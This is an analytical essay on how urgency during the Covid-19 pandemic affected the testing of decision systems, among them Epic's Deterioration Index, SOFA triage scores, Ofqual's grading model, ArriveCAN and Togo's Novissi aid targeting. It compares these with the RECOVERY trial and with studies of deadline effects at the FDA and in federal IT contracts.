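Epic sells electronic record systems to hospitals. Its Deterioration Index is a score from 0 to 100 that the software recalculates every 15 minutes from a patient's age, vital signs, nursing assessments and blood tests. In *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients*, Singh, Valley and colleagues (2021) explain that Epic built the index with records from three healthcare organisations between 2012 and 2016. The researchers knew of no peer-reviewed test of its accuracy in any kind of patient.

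KFF Health News' *'Err On The Side Of Patient Care'* summarises a report of 24 April 2020 by the news site STAT, which found that dozens of hospitals were already using the index to predict which Covid-19 patients would become critically ill, while many were still struggling to validate it. Normally they would have tried it on hundreds of patients and refined it before changing how they worked. This is good evidence that the emergency lowered the bar inside hospitals, because STAT describes both the usual test and the reason for skipping it.

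By 18 May, Epic (2020) had reported that 21 organisations had used the index for more than 16,000 Covid-19 patients, and that a study across six health systems had found it effective. At one hospital group, Parkview Health, the index had shown a high risk more than three hours ahead in over 40% of cases where a patient needed a ventilator. In the rest, which could be nearly 60%, it gave less warning or none. Mark Pierce, Parkview's chief medical information officer, said hospitals had to do their best with the numbers they had and "err on the side of patient care". But it isn't obvious that using the index does so, since a score that misses most of the sickest patients can do harm if staff find it reassuring.

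The University of Michigan was better prepared because it had been running the index in shadow mode since late 2018. Singh and colleagues could therefore compare the scores with outcomes in 392 Covid-19 hospital stays between 9 March and 20 May 2020. In 103 of these stays, the patient needed intensive care or a ventilator, or died.

The AUROC was 0.79. At the alarm level the researchers chose, the index would have flagged 14% of patients, and 74% of the flagged patients deteriorated. The median warning time was 24 hours. But the alarm would have caught only 39% of the patients who deteriorated, missing about 63 of the 103. The index was also a poor guide to who could safely move to less intensive care. Among patients still in hospital and stable after two days, the AUROC fell to 0.65, and one in ten of those with the lowest scores later deteriorated.

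Researchers later ran more tests of the index. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined seven studies of it. The largest was *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024).

| Patients | Hospital stays | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Covid-19, Michigan, first study | 392 | 0.79 |
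| Covid-19, Michigan, second study | 607 | 0.80 |
| Other illnesses, Michigan, second study | 21,740 | 0.80 |
| Covid-19, later study | 500 | 0.63 |
| All ward patients, seven Yale hospitals | 362,926 | 0.81 |
| Seven studies combined | 542,983 | 0.79 |

The second Michigan study is the most informative because it shows that the index ranked Covid-19 patients about as well as it ranked others in the same hospital. The 0.63 comes from *Augmenting existing deterioration indices with chest radiographs to predict clinical deterioration*, which used the highest score in each four-hour window. Using the highest score may explain some of the difference, but the result is also a reason not to assume that 0.80 applies everywhere.

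Most of this evidence suggests that using an old model on a new disease did not go badly, but the Epic index wasn't very good to begin with. Edelson and colleagues found that NEWS, a public score that nurses can calculate by hand, did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.83. At matched high-risk alarm levels, NEWS gave a median warning of eight hours and the Epic index one hour. Byrd, Southwell and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, tested the index on 13,737 patients. They found that, over whole hospital stays, it was poor at distinguishing patients who deteriorated from those who did not, and that it performed worse for American Indian and Alaska Native patients.

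Epic's own figure for the index, 0.80, was close to the combined result, whereas the Epic Sepsis Model did much worse in independent tests than Epic had reported. But independent tests were already lacking before Covid-19, so the pandemic can't have caused that. It did lead hospitals to skip the local trial each would normally have run. Hospitals also had less to lose by waiting for that trial than it seemed, because they could have used NEWS in the meantime, though they did not yet have a comparison as large as the Yale study.

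Another tool was tested much more thoroughly during the same emergency. *Multisite implementation of a workflow-integrated machine learning system* describes software that helped emergency departments decide which patients with known or suspected Covid-19 to admit. Its developers built it using data from 21,452 patients, tested it on 4,322 further visits before doctors saw its output, and tested it again on 11,348 visits after launch. The AUROC stayed between 0.85 and 0.91.

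### SOFA scores in plans for rationing ventilators

American health authorities and hospitals also prepared for ventilator shortages. Many of their plans, known as crisis standards of care, used the SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) score to set priorities. SOFA gives 0 to 4 points for each of six organ systems, for a worst possible total of 24: the lungs, circulation, liver, kidneys, nervous system and blood clotting. The total can be added up by hand, but a plan that ranks patients by it still applies a fixed rule to a life-or-death decision.

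Many guidelines treated a SOFA score of 6 or more as a sign that a patient was unlikely to survive. *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality in patients* found that only 33% of Covid-19 patients at or above that level died, so about two-thirds of this low-priority group survived with treatment. Age alone predicted deaths better than SOFA in Covid-19 patients, but SOFA did better in a comparison group of other intensive-care patients. This suggests that the score was poorly suited to Covid-19, not that it was worthless. Using age instead would be difficult because many people would object to denying someone a ventilator for being old.

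The score's errors also varied by race. Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, studied 95,549 intensive-care patients and found that Black patients were less likely to die than white patients with equal scores. A triage plan based on SOFA would therefore overstate Black patients' risk of death and give some of them lower priority. Studies of Covid-19 patients are consistent with this. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* found that Black patients at five Yale hospitals had greater odds of scoring 6 or more. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* also found higher scores among Black patients, but no significant difference in deaths or admissions to intensive care. That study covered only one health system, so it may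 have missed a real difference in these outcomes.

The research is good evidence of a flaw in the plans, but it remains unclear whether any hospital refused a patient a ventilator because of a SOFA score. The studies compare scores with outcomes and work out what the plans would have done, rather than following patients through a rationing decision. A state can also put its crisis standards into force without any hospital having to choose between two patients.

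The emergency only partly excuses that flaw. In March 2020 nobody had enough data to test SOFA on Covid-19 patients, but it could have been checked for errors by race using the ordinary intensive-care records that hospitals had kept for years.

### How RECOVERY tested treatments within weeks

British researchers were equally short of time and data when they set up the RECOVERY trial, which tested drugs rather than software. *Benefit assessment of digital health applications* notes that the researchers planned the trial in two days. Recruitment began nine days after they submitted the protocol, according to *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality*. Doctors randomly assigned patients to usual care alone or with one of several drugs.

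*Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective* reports that the trial enrolled its first patients on 19 March 2020 and had randomised 11,303 people at 176 hospitals by 8 June. On 16 June the researchers announced that dexamethasone, a steroid, reduced deaths, with the greatest benefit among patients on ventilators, whose deaths fell by about a third. The trial also found that hydroxychloroquine, which doctors were already using widely, did not work and was probably harmful. If an agency had waived testing because patients were dying, doctors would have kept giving them hydroxychloroquine.

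The size of the trial mattered because most treatments have modest effects. Suppose 25% of patients die under usual care and a drug reduces this to 22%. With n patients in each group, the 95% margin of error for the difference is roughly 1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 × 0.75 / n). For 200 patients per group that is 8.5 percentage points, far too wide to detect a three-point difference. For 2,000 per group it is 2.7 points, which would usually be just enough to suggest a benefit.

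RECOVERY reached such numbers by requiring little work from each hospital. Over the 81 days to 8 June, the average hospital enrolled fewer than one patient a day. At that pace, a single hospital would have needed about 39 years to enrol 11,303 patients. *Large simple randomized controlled trials* traces the design to ISIS-2, a 1980s trial of heart attack treatments that minimised the work of enrolling a patient so that busy hospitals could take part. RECOVERY had only three basic entry criteria, and doctors could leave out any drug they thought unsuitable for a patient. The main outcome was whether the patient was alive after 28 days, which can be judged without a specialist.

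The researchers also saved time by taking data from routine health records. *The Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Oncology Care and Clinical Trials* describes how a data platform called DigiTrials combined patient records from across the health service. The researchers analysed results as they came in, so they could drop a drug that had failed and add a new one without starting another trial.

The RECOVERY trial still kept the usual protections. *Convalescent plasma in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)* records that the UK medicines regulator and a research ethics committee approved the trial, and that patients or their legal representatives gave written consent. The trial was not blinded, however, so doctors and patients knew who was getting which drug. That matters little when the outcome is death, but it could have distorted a more subjective measure, such as how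 ill a patient felt. By contrast, the American regulator let companies sell antibody tests that spring before it had reviewed them.

RECOVERY is strong evidence that an emergency can speed up rigorous testing, but the researchers who set it up in nine days relied on a national health service, a clinical research network, and people who knew how to run large, simple trials, all of which Britain already had. A hospital group without these could not have matched that timetable.

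Hospitals could still have tested software the same way. Several groups using the Epic index could have shown its alerts in randomly chosen wards and hidden them in others, then compared deaths using the records they already kept. Staff who move between wards would have blurred the comparison, so randomising whole hospitals might have worked better, though it would have required more hospitals. Such a trial would have measured whether acting on the alerts saved lives, which cannot be determined from an AUROC.

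Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* describes a later study in which 11 American hospitals connected the index to their rapid response teams, after a pilot at one of them and several years of preparation. The death rate among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The study compared patients before and after the change, so other improvements in care may have contributed, and the researchers partly credit staff training. Even so, a score with mediocre accuracy may be useful if a hospital has worked out who should respond to it and how.

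## Exam grades, border orders and cash payments in the pandemic

The pandemic also led governments to build decision systems for people who were not ill. England had to award school grades without exams, Canada had to tell arriving travellers whether to quarantine, and Togo wanted to send money to its poorest rural people without knowing who they were. All three governments began work in March or April 2020, but they tested their systems very differently before those systems affected anyone.

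### How Ofqual's model set grades

On 18 March 2020 the Education Secretary cancelled that summer's exams in England. The exam regulator, Ofqual, had to find another way to award about 4.8 million GCSE grades, mostly to 16-year-olds, and 718,000 A-level grades, which universities use to choose 18-year-old applicants. The Education Secretary also directed that the national spread of grades should be similar to that of earlier years.

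Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains that teachers estimated the grade each student would probably have got and ranked the students taking each subject. Ofqual trusted the rankings more, because research suggests that people are better at comparing students than at predicting their grades. The teachers' grades were also generous. Using them alone would have raised the share of A-level grades at A*, the top grade, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%.

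For most A-level classes, the exam boards then took four steps:

1. They worked out what share of the school's students had reached each grade in that subject over the previous three years.
2. Using national data, they predicted how those former students should have done, given their GCSE results, and made the same prediction for the current class.
3. They added the difference between the two predictions to the school's past record, so a class with better GCSEs than its predecessors got more high grades.
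4. They handed out the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

For each grade, the share of the class at that grade or above was c + r(q − p). In this formula, c is the share of past students who reached the grade, p is the national prediction for those students, q is the national prediction for the current class, and r is the proportion of students with earlier results on record. The boards then adjusted the results slightly to get the right national totals. The formula did not use teachers' grades, which counted only where a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject across the current and past years.

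### A strong pupil at a weak school

Suppose 60 students took A-level chemistry at a school over three years. None got an A* or an A, 12 got a B, 24 a C, 15 a D and 6 an E, and 3 failed. This year's class has 20 students, all with GCSE results on record. Nineteen have GCSE results similar to those of the earlier students, but one has much better results. Nationally, students with GCSE results like hers have a 40% chance of an A*, an 80% chance of at least an A and a 95% chance of at least a B. Her teacher ranks her first and expects her to get an A*.

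| | A* | A or above | B or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past students at the school (c) | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| National prediction for past students (p) | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| National prediction for this class (q) | 3.0% | 8.8% | 23.8% |
| Adjusted share (c + q − p) | 2.0% | 3.8% | 23.8% |
| Students out of 20 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 4.8 |

The nearest whole numbers are no A*, one A and four Bs, so she gets the A. If her GCSEs had been as ordinary as her classmates' and she had begun to excel only afterwards, the two national predictions would be equal and the class would get no As. She would get a B because nobody at her school had recently done better. Her teacher's ranking doesn't show how far ahead she is of the second-best student. In a tiny class at a school that had rarely taught chemistry, the teacher's A* would have counted for much more.

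### What the back-testing measured

In April and May, Ofqual and outside experts compared 11 versions of possible models by predicting the 2019 grades from earlier years' data and counting how often the predictions were exactly right. The chosen method was consistently among the most accurate, and four exam boards could easily run it in the same way.

The model predicted the exact grade less than 80% of the time in every subject on Ofqual's charts. The regulator gave more prominence to how often the model came within one grade.

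| Subjects tested | Result within one grade |
|---|---|
| 55 A levels, leaving out schools with fewer than 10 entries | Over 90% of students in 51 subjects |
| 22 GCSEs | Over 90% of students in 12 subjects |
| GCSE English language, English literature and mathematics | At least 99% of students |

The figures for most GCSEs are probably slightly too low, because a recent change of grading scale left the testers with less past data than the live model would have. But coming within one grade is an easy standard to meet. At a sample school in Ofqual's report, 89 students had taken a subject over three years, and giving all of them a C would have been within one grade of the actual result for 70%. A single grade can also decide whether a student gets a university place.

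The back-test also didn't use teachers' rankings. Nobody had collected any in 2019, so Ofqual ranked the students by their actual exam marks, which no teacher could have predicted perfectly. Recent studies had found correlations of 0.76 to 0.85 between teachers' estimates and actual grades, which is good but well short of perfect, so the live model must have been less accurate than the tested one. Ofqual could have estimated the loss of accuracy by shuffling the 2019 rankings until they were about as accurate as teachers' estimates, then running the model again.

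In A-level biology, the predictions were less accurate for schools with weaker past results. Ofqual argued that this did not put those schools at a disadvantage, since the errors went in both directions. That is true of a school's average, but a student whose own grade is too low is still at a disadvantage. The evidence of bias against poorer students is weak. According to Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020), the gaps between teachers' grades and the model's were similar across social groups, though they were larger for better-off students at A and A* and for poorer students at lower grades.

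### Why the grades lasted four days

Ofqual had told schools in May which years of results the model would use, but it published the accuracy figures only on 13 August, the day students received their A-level grades. Students who had lost university places protested, and on 17 August the government and Ofqual abandoned the model's grades. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, said the approach had caused anguish and damaged public confidence. Students kept the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020).

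With more testing, Ofqual could have warned ministers. It could have searched the 2019 results for students whose grades were higher than any at their school in the previous three years, then checked what the model would have given them. That would have taken perhaps a day and shown how many students were like the one in the chemistry class.

But it would not have given Ofqual a way to grade students fairly. A grade is supposed to describe a student's own work, and in most subjects exam boards had not checked any. Ofqual had rejected predicting each student's grade from their earlier results, partly because this would be close to profiling. The model it chose instead relied on the results of other people who had attended the same school.

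Ofqual pointed out that examiners also disagree, and that the model's accuracy in predicting exact grades was in a similar range to the consistency of ordinary marking. But in a normal year a student who suspects a mistake can have the paper re-marked. In 2020 the main remedy was to sit an exam in the autumn, too late for many university courses.

The problem was therefore more with the task than with the testing, which was fairly thorough for five months' work. The pandemic prevented exams, but keeping the national spread of grades steady was a policy choice, which the government abandoned within four days. Since no student received less than the teacher's grade, at least 13.9% of A-level grades must have been A*, nearly twice the 2019 share.

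### ArriveCAN's mistaken quarantine orders

ArriveCAN was an app that collected travel and vaccination details from people entering Canada and determined whether they had to quarantine. The Canada Border Services Agency launched it on 29 April 2020, about a month after the Public Health Agency of Canada asked for it. By October 2022 it had handled submissions for about 46 million travellers, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Investigation into the contracting practices of the Canada Border Services Agency* (2026).

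Version 3.0 of the ArriveCAN app, released on 28 June 2022, wrongly told about 10,200 vaccinated Apple users to quarantine. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Erroneous quarantine notifications from ArriveCAN* (2023) traces the error to forms that users saved after selecting the travellers for a trip and finished later. For these users, the app never calculated whether they were exempt from quarantine, so it kept the default value, which treated them as not exempt.

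Border officers could have caught this, but they worked in a separate program that made its own assessment and correctly showed these travellers as exempt. The app updated its record only if an officer changed something, and they saw nothing to change. After the travellers had gone home, the app sent them orders to quarantine or face fines of up to $5,000.

The agency had run more than 1,800 test cases on this version, and another 2,700 to check that older features still worked. The fault affected 0.5% of submissions during the period, so a random sample of 1,800 real submissions would have contained about nine affected ones. But testers normally write their cases rather than sample real submissions, and apparently nobody wrote one for a user who saves the form and returns to it. Afterwards the agency added 100 test cases for the save feature.

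The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada argued that the agency should have first identified the errors that would hurt people most and tested thoroughly for them. The agency had reason to anticipate mistaken quarantine instructions, because since at least April 2022 its contact page had included a form for people whom the app had told to quarantine even though they had qualified as fully vaccinated at the border.

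The agency found the fault on 14 July and fixed it on 20 July. The travellers received a correction by email on 26 July. Anyone who arrived before 12 July and obeyed the order would already have spent 14 days in isolation. An official assessment in October 2021 had placed ArriveCAN on the second of Canada's four impact levels, partly because an officer would review doubtful cases and could quickly reverse a mistake. A test that followed a few travellers from the form to the notifications sent after their arrival would have checked that assumption.

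### Missing test records

The June 2022 release was one of 177 versions of the app. The Auditor General of Canada's *Report 1—ArriveCAN* (2024) examined the records for the 25 that made major changes. For 12 of them, the auditors found no evidence that the agency had completed user testing. Ten more had a test method but incomplete results, and only three had complete results.

The team may have run the tests even though the records are missing. The Office of the Information Commissioner of Canada's *Canada Border Services Agency (Re), 2026 OIC 46* (2026) describes how the team used the messaging service Slack, with separate channels for bugs, release testing and regression testing. The agency deleted all the Slack content in May 2023 without reviewing it. Officials said they had kept the important records elsewhere, but if so, the auditors should have found more complete results. At best,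 the agency tested many major releases without keeping results that anyone could check before approving the launch.

Urgency clearly weakened controls in the early months. The agency issued 86 of the 177 versions by the end of 2020. It told the auditors it had understood that quick delivery meant fewer controls and less documentation. One interviewee told the Information Commissioner's investigators that senior leaders had put rapid delivery above everything else.

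Urgency is a weaker explanation for the mistake in 2022. The agency said constantly changing emergency orders had forced it to compromise on good practice. But releases had slowed to 32 in the first ten months of 2022, and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada noted that the agency had not identified any urgent rule change behind the error. The commissioner would allow some latitude at the start of a crisis, but not two years later. The agency may have kept habits it formed under pressure in 2020, though its poor record-keeping makes this hard to establish.

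### Ranking poverty from phone records in Togo

Togo launched Novissi, a programme of emergency cash payments, in April 2020. The government first paid informal workers in and around the capital, Lomé, whom it identified from the occupations listed in the voter register. Later that year the government and the charity GiveDirectly wanted to extend the programme to the rural poor, but Togo had no register of household incomes, and its last census, from 2011, contained no data on wealth.

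Researchers used satellite images to choose the places. Existing models, trained on household surveys from neighbouring countries, had estimated the relative wealth of every 2.4-kilometre square in Togo. The researchers averaged these estimates for each canton, the smallest administrative district, giving more weight to squares with more people. The government then focused on the 100 poorest of the 397 cantons.

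The programme used phone records to choose which people to pay. In September 2020 surveyors phoned subscribers who seemed to live in those cantons and completed 8,915 usable interviews about their households and possessions. The researchers used the answers to estimate how poor each person was. They then trained a machine-learning model to predict these estimates from hundreds of measures of phone use, such as where people made calls, how much they called at night and how they used mobile money. The model could score every subscriber in the country, interviewed or not. The programme had enough money to pay the poorest 29% of those who registered in the eligible cantons.

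### How many of the poorest the model missed

Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, compared this method with the alternatives. Their main measure was the exclusion error, the share of the poorest 29% whom a method would leave out. They calculated it for the rural programme using the 2020 phone survey, and for a hypothetical nationwide programme using in-person interviews Togo's statistics office conducted in 2018 and 2019.

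| Method | Missed, rural programme | Missed, nationwide simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Phone data and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
| Informal workers, as in Lomé | 78% | 76% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Household poverty scorecard | No data | 40% |
| Ideal, up-to-date register | No data | 37% |

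Among 1,000 rural subscribers, the poorest 29% would be 290 people. Payments targeted with the phone model would reach about 136 of them, compared with about 113 if the poorest prefectures were chosen instead. This difference is well beyond sampling error. In the nationwide simulation, the phone model's two-point advantage over targeting by canton could be chance, and paying farm workers, the poorest occupation, did slightly better than the model.

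A good register would have clearly outperformed the phone model, but Togo could not build one in the middle of the pandemic. It would also have been expensive. J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data* puts the usual cost of screening at $10 to $50 per household. Screening the programme's 154,238 registrants would have cost between $1.5 million and $7.7 million if each belonged to a different household. The budget for payments was $4 million.

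The researchers who evaluated the model had also built it, and their rural test used a rough measure of poverty. Interviewers could not record a household's full spending by phone, so the researchers estimated it from possessions and family details, which explained only about 48% of the variation in spending nationally. They had planned a large in-person survey for early 2021 but postponed it because of a new wave of Covid-19.

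### What Togo tested before and after paying

Before rural registration in November and December 2020, the researchers had run the phone survey, trained the model on it and scored the subscribers. Their training method included checking predictions against interviews held back from training. This is much less than a pilot, but the survey was new and covered the people the programme was meant for. The survey's age mattered because Aiken and colleagues found that using a model or phone data about 18 months out of date cut precision by 10% to 14%, which removed nearly all of the phone-based method's advantage over geographic methods. The full evaluation appeared in March 2022, long after the payments.

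It became clear only at launch who would register. About 40% of eligible people tried, and 72% of those succeeded, after four attempts on average. If these hurdles and the model's errors were independent, only about 14% of the poorest eligible people would have received money (0.40 × 0.72 × 0.47). This figure is rough because, as the researchers stress, the causes of exclusion overlap, but more people missed out by not registering than through the model's mistakes. A trial in a few villages could have revealed the registration problem earlier.

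The fairness results have a similar limit. Among people with phone records, the model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men. But in rural areas only 33% of women owned a phone, compared with 71% of men, and people needed access to a phone to receive the payments.

### Targets, alternatives and corrections

Togo's model made far more mistakes than ArriveCAN, but it is the easiest of the three systems to defend, partly because the researchers could roughly measure what they were trying to predict by asking people about their households. The RECOVERY drug trial had a similar advantage, since deaths are easy to count. Ofqual could check its predictions for 2019 but not for 2020, because the exams needed to check them were cancelled. ArriveCAN's failure is the hardest to excuse on technical grounds, because the right answer was usually clear from the quarantine rules.

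The alternatives to each system also differed. An exclusion error of 53% is high, but the government's geographic options would have produced errors of 61% or 67%. Ofqual's obvious alternative was to use the teachers' grades, but it had no comparable grades from earlier years on which to test that approach. The border agency could simply have kept using the previous version of the app. Delaying version 3.0 for another week of testing would probably have done little harm, unless the release contained an urgent change that the agency never mentioned.

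Corrections were imperfect in all three cases. Ofqual's reversal restored grades within days, but universities had already begun allocating places. Canada's border agency emailed travellers after four weeks and at first refused to correct its own records, which it did only in May 2023. In Togo, the researchers could retrain the model with a new survey, but a person wrongly scored as too rich would have struggled to challenge a score based on hundreds of details of phone use. The model's mistakes left people without a new payment, whereas the errors in England and Canada deprived people of university places or two weeks of freedom.

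## Whether urgency itself causes weaker testing

The case histories so far include rushed projects that went wrong, such as ArriveCAN, and others that succeeded, such as the RECOVERY drug trial. Counting them would not show whether urgency weakens testing, because failures attract far more investigation than successes.

### How investigations distort the count

Suppose a government launches 500 systems, 100 of them in a hurry, and badly tests a fifth of the rushed systems and a fifth of the rest, so haste makes no difference to testing. But rushed systems tend to be large and politically prominent, so suppose that auditors and journalists expose 60% of the badly tested rushed systems and 20% of the other badly tested ones.

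| | Rushed | Not rushed |
|---|---|---|
| Systems launched | 100 | 400 |
| Badly tested | 20 | 80 |
| Exposed by an investigation | 12 | 16 |

Rushed systems make up 20% of the launches but 43% of the known failures. The 28 investigations alone could overstate the danger of haste. They could also understate it, since a government may shut down an emergency system within months, before anyone has examined it. Correcting for either bias requires knowing how many systems the government launched, how many it rushed, and how many of the rushed systems worked.

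### Lists of cancelled systems

Two research teams have compiled lists of systems that organisations gave up or came under pressure to give up. In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) identified 61 systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned. They asked experts for examples and searched news reports and official documents, so systems that somebody had written about were more likely to be included. They recorded every factor that contributed to each decision.

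| Factor | Systems |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| Company withdrew the system | 3 |

The factors total 147, more than two per system, and none of them is haste. They explain why a system ended, but the effect of urgency depends on what happened before the system began. A system that a government dropped because it didn't work may have been tested for three weeks or three years.

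The list also gives the stage at which each system ended. Eighteen entries are bans or moratoriums, mostly on facial recognition. Of the other 43, three ended during development, nine after a pilot and 31 after the system was in use. Testing could catch a much larger share of bad systems than these figures suggest (12 of 43, or about a quarter), because an agency that quietly drops a tool after a poor pilot leaves little for a researcher to find.

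*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 systems that critics wanted abandoned, 24 of which had been. The researchers chose cases that had enough public documentation to build a timeline, drew them from a range of fields, and stopped adding cases when new ones revealed no new themes. This suited their aim of understanding how campaigns against algorithms succeed, but it means that 24 out of 40 is not an abandonment rate for algorithms in general.

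Their data, the *Fall of an Algorithm Case Database*, include the years each system was launched and abandoned and how long it took for criticism to begin. Of the 35 systems that went into use, six drew criticism within a month, but 14 were first criticized more than a year after launch. By then, staff may have left and test records may be gone. The database has no column for deadlines or for testing before launch, and Ofqual's grading model is the only entry whose summary mentions an emergency. Launch dates are also sometimes uncertain. The entry for the Epic Sepsis Model gives 2015 in one column and 2017 in another.

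### Two failures without an emergency

The Epic Sepsis Model is a warning score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, sold by the company behind the Deterioration Index. Hundreds of American hospitals had it before University of Michigan researchers published the first large independent test in 2021, covering about 38,000 hospital stays. The AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. For every 1,000 stays, the results work out as follows:

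| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 |

The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and about seven in eight alerts were false alarms. Some of the 22 correct alerts were redundant because doctors were already treating the patient.

Time pressure is an unlikely explanation for this. Even if the model launched on the later date, hospitals had about three years before the pandemic to run it in the background and compare its alerts with diagnoses. They already had simpler ways of spotting patients at risk, and the speed with which sepsis kills is a reason to install a model that works, though a hospital might have felt that patients would die each month it went without a warning system. A single hospital may also have faced its own deadline, such as the date for switching to new record software, which would not show up in a national study.

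Michigan's unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to automatically accuse people of benefit fraud. Redden and colleagues date this use to between 2013 and 2015. The state later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the software had made without human involvement and concluded that 93%, or nearly 21,000, were wrong.

Unemployment in Michigan had peaked four years before the launch, so a surge of claims probably did not cause the weak testing. The contract must have had delivery dates, and one of them may have cut the testing short. But with an error rate of 93%, a caseworker who checked 20 of the findings by hand would probably have found 18 or 19 mistakes. That check would have taken a few days, which almost any schedule could allow. The agency also kept using the software for about two years after the launch, when it no longer had a launch date to meet.

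Both systems show that an organisation can skip basic tests when nobody is rushing it. They are famous because they failed, so we can't infer from them how common such failures are.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Better evidence comes from outside AI, where researchers have compared many decisions made by the same agency with and without time pressure. In these quasi-experiments, a rule or calendar date determines which decisions are made under time pressure, rather than a researcher assigning them at random.

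In 1992 Congress let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers. In return, the agency agreed to decide 90% of applications by a deadline. The deadline is six months for priority drugs, and for others it was 12 months at first and later 10. Missing the target could cost the agency tens of millions of dollars in fees. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

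*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that drug approvals bunched just before review deadlines. A priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in month six as in month four, and the rate fell steeply by month eight. There was no peak at six months before the deadlines existed.

The researchers then followed 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. For drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline, the odds of later needing a new "black-box" warning, a prominent safety warning on the label, were 3.27 times those for drugs approved at other times. Their odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high. The researchers adjusted for the disease each drug treated, its priority status, its novelty and the company's experience.

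These ratios are based on few drugs. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that the FDA had already found mistakes in a shorter study Carpenter published in 2008. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings, replied that others were missing from the FDA's records, and released the data.

| Share of drugs with a severe safety problem | Approved near the deadline | Approved at other times |
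|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 14% | 3% |
| Corrected figures | 15% | 5% |

The corrected figures represent about 13 drugs out of 88 and 11 out of 226. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 8 points, so reclassifying a handful of drugs could make it disappear. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalysed the 2012 study by Carpenter and colleagues. After correcting errors in the data and adding variables they thought the study should have included, they reported no robust or statistically significant link between deadlines and safety problems. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so the agency had a stake in the answer, but that doesn't make the reanalysis wrong. However, a non-significant result based on so few safety problems doesn't show that the deadlines were harmless.

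Another difficulty, which cleaner data would not remove, is that reviewers probably take longer over drugs that worry them, so risky drugs may reach the deadline because they are risky. Looking at calendar dates can avoid this problem, because December comes at the same time for every drug. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that drug approvals surge in December across the United States, Europe and Asia, although they knew of no regulator with a formal year-end target. Approvals also rise in the week before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and before Lunar New Year only in Asia, so regulators seem to be finishing pending work before holidays and the end of the year.

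Drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reported adverse effects than drugs for the same disease approved at other times in the same year. The December drugs were no more novel than the others. Companies also didn't seem to be timing risky applications for December decisions, because American drugs whose application dates made them due for a decision that month had no more problems than the rest. Haste is therefore a more plausible cause here than in the deadline studies. But the American estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from roughly no difference to 50% more adverse effects, and reports of side effects are a crude measure of safety.

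In all these studies, the companies had finished their clinical trials before the review began, so haste could only affect how carefully officials read the evidence and wrote the label. The equivalent for an automated decision system is the final approval, when someone reads the test report and decides whether the results are good enough and what limits to put on the system's use.

### IT contracts signed in the last week of the budget year

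Most American federal agencies lose any money they have not committed by 30 September. *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2017) found that agencies spend 4.9 times as much on contracts in the last week of the budget year as in an average week. It also compared 686 large IT projects, worth $130 billion, by the date of the first contract. The government had rated each project from 0 to 10, based on its cost, its punctuality and the judgement of the agency's chief information officer.

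Projects begun in the last week had 2.2 to 5.6 times the odds of a lower rating, depending on which other factors the model included. They scored one point lower on average, and the difference was greatest among expensive projects.

| Projects rated below 4 out of 10 | Begun in the last week | Begun earlier |
|---|---|---|
| As a share of spending | 48.7% | 8.6% |
| As a share of projects | 10.6% | 5.7% |

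Only about 10 of the roughly 96 last-week projects had a rating below 4, so a few very large failures account for most of the gap in the first row. Last-week projects still had lower ratings in a model that counted every project equally and used the whole rating scale, a result that chance alone would produce about one time in fifty. Liebman and Mahoney think the true gap is probably wider, because the ratings covered only active projects, and agencies may already have cancelled the worst ones.

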